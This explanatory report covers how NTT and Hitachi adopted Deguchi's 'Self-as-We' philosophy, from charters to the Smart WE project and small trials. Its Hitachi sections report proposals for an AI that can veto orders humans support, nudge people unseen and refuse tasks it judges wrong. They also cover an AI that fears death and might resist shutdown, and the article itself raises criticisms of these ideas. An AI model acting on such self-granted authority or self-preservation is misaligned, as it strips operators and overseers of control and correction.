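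Both board members NTT named at the founding came from NTT. Akira Shimada, NTT's chief executive at the time, hoped the research would help guide technology policy by the 2030s, when he expected IOWN to be in wide use. An institute that proposes values for technology companies may find it harder to criticise the company that founded it. NTT's involvement could also give the institute's proposals a better chance of reaching people who make products.

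The institute held its first Kyoto Conference on 23 and 24 September 2025, with about 600 participants. AI was one of many topics, along with democracy, the arts and the role of industry. In the round-table sessions, groups of about ten people and a facilitator talked for about 40 minutes. Congrès, which ran the event, reports lively discussion but no agreed principles for AI.

### Responsible AI, and NTT's actual rules

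Sawada and Deguchi set out their views on responsible AI in a joint promotional article on NTT's website. The *Wall Street Journal*'s advertising department produced it. The article does not name Self-as-We, but Deguchi draws the same contrast between "I" and "we". He says AI has mostly empowered individuals, which can isolate them. He would prefer developers to treat groups as the main users and encourage people to use AI together in shared spaces.

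This is one of Deguchi's more practical suggestions, because a company could test whether people talk to one another more when they share an AI system. The company would still have to deal with privacy, since people may ask a private assistant about an illness or a bad manager but not ask one they share with colleagues.

Sawada concentrates on governance. He says that laws alone are not enough and that companies must consider ethics before they develop an AI system. He also wants a network of many AIs in which AIs govern other AIs. The article does not explain how this would fit with Deguchi's view that humans should have the final say.

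In the article, NTT also gives examples of its work, including driverless transport in Japan, medical imaging in Singapore and a Spanish project that makes digital twins of disabled workers to show employers what the workers can do. The Spanish twins fit the rule that a twin should connect its original with others, but NTT does not attribute them to Deguchi's ideas.

NTT (2021) based its Global Sustainability Charter on Self-as-We, and NTT's *Sustainability Charter* (2024) keeps the concept. The 2021 version listed 30 activities, from recycling equipment to supporting parents at work, but included no rule for AI. NTT said it would tie part of executives' pay to carbon neutrality, diversity and one kind of business revenue, so executives would have a financial reason to pursue some of the charter's aims.

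NTT set out its AI policy in a separate document, the AI Charter, which it announced in June 2024 together with a new AI governance office (NTT, 2024). The charter's six principles cover sustainable development, human autonomy, fairness and openness, security, privacy, and communication with society. NTT mentions neither Deguchi nor Self-as-We in the charter, and no other NTT rule for AI or for a product is known to cite the concept.

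The principle of human autonomy is closest to Deguchi's concerns. NTT writes there that AI is more than a tool and may change people's consciousness, and Deguchi would agree. But NTT's remedy is to respect human autonomy when designing and using AI. This resembles the rule that Deguchi attributes to Verbeek and wants to go beyond, although "human autonomy" could also cover people deciding together.

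NTT's staff assess each AI project with a standard risk checklist. In its April 2025 report for the OECD's Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, through which AI developers describe their safety practices, NTT said it bases its definitions of risk on the EU's AI Act and Japan's AI guidelines for business.

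## Hitachi: the laboratory at Kyoto University and the Smart WE project

Hitachi works with Deguchi's group at his own university, where it opened the Hitachi Kyoto University Laboratory in June 2016 to identify the social problems of 2050 and suggest ways to address them. According to a 2023 overview of the laboratory, its researchers first studied AI that learns from evolution and later turned to social systems that learn from human culture. They feared that by 2050 people might have nothing to believe in, nothing to rely on and nothing to do. The last fear resembles what Deguchi calls human unemployment.

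Like Deguchi, Hitachi's researchers expected both sides to gain. They hoped the humanities would help them choose problems as well as solve them. According to the overview, companies tend to judge such partnerships by the new businesses they produce, and universities by the research money they bring in. Hitachi wanted a measure of quality instead, but did not propose one.

### Smart WE

The laboratory and Kyoto's philosophers started the Smart WE project in the 2022 financial year. The laboratory wrote in its programme for a January 2023 symposium that Smart WE is meant to strengthen the bonds within a community, whereas most digital technology is meant to increase what an individual can do. Deguchi gave the project's question in his slides for that event, *WEターン* ("WE-turn", 2023): how can digitalisation bring about a better "we", and well-being for that "we"?

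Two public grants support the work. One, from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), runs from 2022 to 2028 and funds research that draws on East Asian thought. The other, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), runs from 2022 to 2026 and funds research on the ethical, legal and social issues that arise when communities adopt smart technology.

Kyoto University lists four working groups: Comparative WE Studies, e-Human, Human Exchange and Consensus Building. Deguchi leads the first two. Yasuhiro Asa, a Hitachi researcher, contributes knowledge of IT to the Consensus Building group.

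The groups reflect Deguchi's concern that real communities are growing weaker while online mobs flourish. He proposes better tools to help the residents of a town reach agreement and act on it, and tools that guide the flow of people in a station or a street so that strangers who cross paths there meet. A "we" that includes e-persons also needs an account of how people and machines should treat each other.

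### An AI that may nudge people and refuse orders

Deguchi offered such an account at the symposium on 26 January 2023, which was mainly about citizens' part in building society. He used Verbeek's example of a phone app that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. The app might gradually lead people to treat eating as health maintenance and forget the other purposes of a shared meal. Deguchi attributes to Verbeek an autonomy rule that designers should prevent this hidden influence.

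Deguchi would allow an e-person to nudge people if this makes the "we" less exclusive or oppressive. He would also let it veto any order that makes the "we" worse, even one that every human member happily supports. This could stop an AI from helping to carry out a popular persecution. But people can't easily object to a nudge they haven't noticed, and an AI that steers everyone towards its own idea of a good "we" would come close to occupying the center, which Deguchi forbids.

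Asa spoke at the same event about more open methods. Hitachi Hyoron's *創造的市民による社会づくりとWellbeingの実現* (2023), a report in the company's technical journal, reports that Asa divided consensus-building into four steps: gathering the people concerned, assigning roles, facilitating the discussion and reaching agreement. Hitachi had built tools for the last two steps, where it expected digital technology to help most, and had begun field trials.

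### What if AI had personhood?

The laboratory and the university held their next symposium in January 2024, on what would happen if AI had personhood and morality. More than 600 people attended in Tokyo or online, according to Hitachi's *"We" Society of Humans and AI*. Deguchi proposed that an AI can have personhood only if it is a moral agent and fears, or at least acts as if it fears, its own death, meaning a permanent loss of function.

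Deguchi calls a machine that can only do right a "moral vending machine", not a moral agent. In his view, a moral agent could do wrong and makes an effort not to. In the 2023 slides he argued that an AI that has learned racism from its training data is merely a bad vending machine, because it felt no conflict, and that engineers should fix it by selecting better data. To make a moral agent, they would have to give a machine inclinations that conflict with morality and let it sometimes give in to them.

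Deguchi thinks only such an AI could be a true partner. In his 2024 slides, *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Towards a WE society where people live with AI that has personhood"), he would give it the same moral standing as a human, including the rights to own property, vote and stand for election.

One objection is that a railway or a hospital would prefer the vending machine. An AI that acts as if it feared death might also resist being switched off, and its owners would then lose their simplest remedy when something goes wrong. In response, Deguchi compares AI to children, whom people raise knowing that they will one day be stronger than their parents. He says society should likewise bring AI up not to oppress the weak. But he thinks engineers, unlike parents, have no right to create something they can't control, so he wants them to hold back until a suitable upbringing is possible.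 This is a substantial restriction, though he gives no test for whether an upbringing has worked.

Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto, approached the subject through liability. Engineers know that a machine-learning system will sometimes fail, so a court could always blame them for failing to prevent a foreseeable harm. But nobody can foresee which image will cause the failure, and on that narrower test a court could never blame them. Inatani's solution, "agile governance", makes the organisation that supplies a system responsible for continually assessing and improving it. A company that deals with problems in good faith would face lighter penalties. Inatani's proposal gives the law a definite party to hold responsible, which Deguchi's "we" does not, because its boundary is uncertain.

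The speakers mostly agreed. Deguchi welcomed agile governance as suited to an East Asian world view. They also agreed that AI needs a body if people are to relate to it as an equal, although Inatani warned that emotional closeness to machines has dangers. The panel, which included NTT's Junji Watanabe, preferred an "Eastern" view of AI as part of a diverse "we" to a "Western" view of it as a tool. This contrast is too simple, since Deguchi took his own precedent for a human-machine partnership from Licklider, an American.

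Hitachi's chief technology officer, Itaru Nishizawa, was more guarded when he closed the event, saying that values differ between countries and regions (Hitachi Hyoron, *人とAIの＜WE＞社会*, 2024). Hitachi left this remark out of its English report.

### What Hitachi took from Deguchi

Tadayuki Matsumura, a chief researcher at the laboratory, connected these ideas to Hitachi's business. When a railway company develops the land along its line, for example, its IT supplier's system also affects residents, whose needs may conflict. An ordinary supplier solves the client's problem and assumes that society will benefit, but Matsumura argued that Hitachi would need to act as a regional coordinator and balance residents' needs fairly. AI that now optimises timetables would have to work with traffic controllers during disruptions and eventually acquire social skills.

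In *〈WE〉社会へ向けたAIの技術動向と社会システムへの実装* ("AI trends and their use in social systems for a WE society"), Matsumura borrows a scale of AI from Deguchi's 2023 book *AI親友論*. It begins with calculators, whose purposes others have fixed, and ends with the e-person. A self-driving AI at the top of the scale could refuse to drive because it judged driving wrong, even if it was technically able to drive.

Matsumura found the AI of the time too cautious because it would not offer its own opinions. He wanted AI that could be a friend or rival and change its mind in debate, as people should. Both sides would share "future responsibility", a commitment to correct their mistakes in the next exchange. That commitment suits a conversation better than a railway, where a mistake can injure someone before anyone can correct it.

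The laboratory's main attempt to put the "we" into software is Social Co-OS, a platform with two loops. The fast loop is meant to encourage cooperation in everyday behaviour. It includes a simulator, trained on 2,000 social psychology papers, that suggests interventions and predicts their effects. Deguchi's permission to nudge people would matter in practice in this loop. The slow loop supports discussion and rule-making.

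### A compromise in Takaharu

The laboratory tried part of the slow loop with 12 people from the town office of Takaharu, in Miyazaki prefecture. In three groups of four, they ranked six factors by how much each would help residents act in environmentally friendly ways. The software then looked for a ranking under which each group would give up about the same amount.

| Rank | Group A | Group B | Group C | Compromise |
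|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Children's knowledge | Residents' sense of connection to the issue | Awareness of saving power | Awareness of saving power |
| 2 | Children spreading the word | Awareness of saving power | Residents' sense of connection to the issue | Children's knowledge |
| 3 | Awareness of saving power | Children spreading the word | Publicity staff's knowledge | Residents' sense of connection to the issue |
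| 4 | Residents' sense of connection to the issue | Publicity staff's knowledge | Children's knowledge | Children spreading the word |
| 5 | Electricity prices | Children's knowledge | Children spreading the word | Publicity staff's knowledge |
| 6 | Publicity staff's knowledge | Electricity prices | Electricity prices | Electricity prices |

A group's sacrifice is the number of swaps between neighbouring items needed to turn its ranking into the compromise. Groups A and B needed four swaps each and group C needed three. A simple vote for the top factor would have produced a three-way tie.

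As the laboratory intended, the compromise spreads disagreement more evenly among the groups, in return for slightly more disagreement overall. Its total of 11 swaps is one more than the minimum, but every ranking that achieves the minimum of ten requires at least one group to accept five or more. No ranking could have limited every group to three, because the total would then be at most nine.

Matsumura says this promotes a society in which people with different opinions accept one another, but gives no figures on whether the groups were satisfied with the result. The calculation gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top, although people usually care more about their first choice.

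The software is only loosely linked to Self-as-We. It starts with separate groups, each with fixed preferences, and its answer would not depend on whether they knew Deguchi's work. It also counts only the participants, while his "we" would include the residents whose behaviour they were discussing. Another tool in the slow loop comes closer to his idea because it looks for a new proposal that includes what matters most to each participant.

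### The utility-and-norm model

Before Smart WE began, Deguchi had worked with the laboratory on a mathematical model of how people weigh their own interests against social norms. *Sustainability and Fairness Simulations Based on Decision-Making Model of Utility Function* (Kato, Kudo and colleagues, 2020) presents the model. Its nine authors included Deguchi and three people from the laboratory.

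A companion paper, *Rational Choice Hypothesis as X-point of Utility Function and Norm Function* (2020), on which Deguchi is also an author, sets out the basic idea. Let x be how much of something a person does, such as using electricity. The value of doing it is the sum of a utility function and a norm function:

V(x) = U(x) + N(x)

Utility, U(x), rises with x, while the norm function, N(x), falls. The hypothesis is that people balance the two and settle at the "X-point", where the curves cross.

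The crossing point can differ from the choice with the highest total value. Suppose U(x) = √x and N(x) = 1 − x. The sum is greatest at x = 0.25, but the curves cross at about 0.38. The X-point is therefore a further assumption about psychology, unless the curves' shapes make the two points coincide.

The researchers used the hypothesis to separate utility from norms in data on electricity use after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and on countries' carbon dioxide emissions. This is difficult because many pairs of curves cross at the same point. For example, a household that uses less power may value power less or feel more pressure to save it. The researchers needed approximations as well as the hypothesis to tell the two apart.

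In the simulation paper, people share a resource, and the norm itself can change. As in equity theory, they compare the value they get for what they do with the value others get. These comparisons update the norm, which then affects what people choose.

This work is not an application of Self-as-We, although Deguchi's name is on the papers. The companion paper starts from utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty). In the simulation, norms grow out of "mutual recognition between the self and others", so the model begins with separate selves and adds the social part afterwards, and nothing in its mathematics requires the self to be a "we".

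### ChatGPT as a mediator

Takeshi Kato, the lead author of both papers, drew on Self-as-We explicitly in *Generative AI trial for nonviolent communication mediation*, a small experiment from 2023. Kato cites Deguchi's chapter on life after COVID-19 "seen from Self-as-We", from the laboratory's 2020 book *Beyond Smart Life*. The concept had therefore reached Hitachi's laboratory at least two years before Smart WE.

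Nonviolent communication is a method for resolving conflict that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed. The world had only a little over 800 certified trainers, so Kato tested whether ChatGPT could do some of their work. It had to rewrite five English sentences for each of the method's four steps:

- **Observation:** say what happened without judging it. Three answers were good, one was neutral and one was poor.
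- **Feelings:** say how one feels without blaming anyone. The results were again three, one and one.
- **Needs:** name the need behind the feeling. The results were the same.
- **Requests:** ask for a specific action without demanding it. One answer was good and four were poor.

ChatGPT often made a request more polite without making it more specific. For example, it reworded "Please respect my privacy" as a kind request to respect the speaker's privacy, without saying what the other person should do. Kato concluded that the tool was not yet practical but might help trainers or people preparing for workshops. The trial used only 20 sentences, so it gives only a first impression, and it tested a version of ChatGPT that newer models have long since surpassed.

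Kato sees the method's concern with what is "alive in us" as close to Deguchi's "we". However, each speaker has to identify their own feelings and needs. This may prepare people well for living together, but it relies on the separate "I" at least as much as on the "we".

### AI colleagues and Hitachi's own rules

Hitachi later published a three-part conversation between Deguchi and two of its staff about generative AI and well-being at work. They asked whether companies might accept AI as a colleague instead of a substitute for labour, and what "colleagueship" would require of it. The second part discussed what people can do and what it means to be human, and the third discussed the role of companies now that, according to its title, the singularity has already come. The idea of an AI colleague applies the fellowship model to office work, although an employer can call an AI a colleague and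 still use it to replace human workers.

No Hitachi product or AI principle appears to cite Self-as-We. Social Co-OS comes closest, but it is a research platform. Hitachi announced its AI ethics principles in February 2021, before Smart WE began. In Hitachi's journal, Jun Yoshida and Kohsuke Yanai introduce the principles with familiar concerns such as safety, privacy, fairness and transparency.

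Hitachi's research and development group also says on its website that "the ultimate decision-making responsibility lies with humans". Deguchi could accept part of this, since he wants people to keep the final say over their own decisions. But the rule would be hard to reconcile with an e-person that has the right to refuse orders. It also does not fit Matsumura's argument at the 2024 symposium, where he described leaving decisions and responsibility to humans as the mainstream Western view and called for AI that takes more risks.
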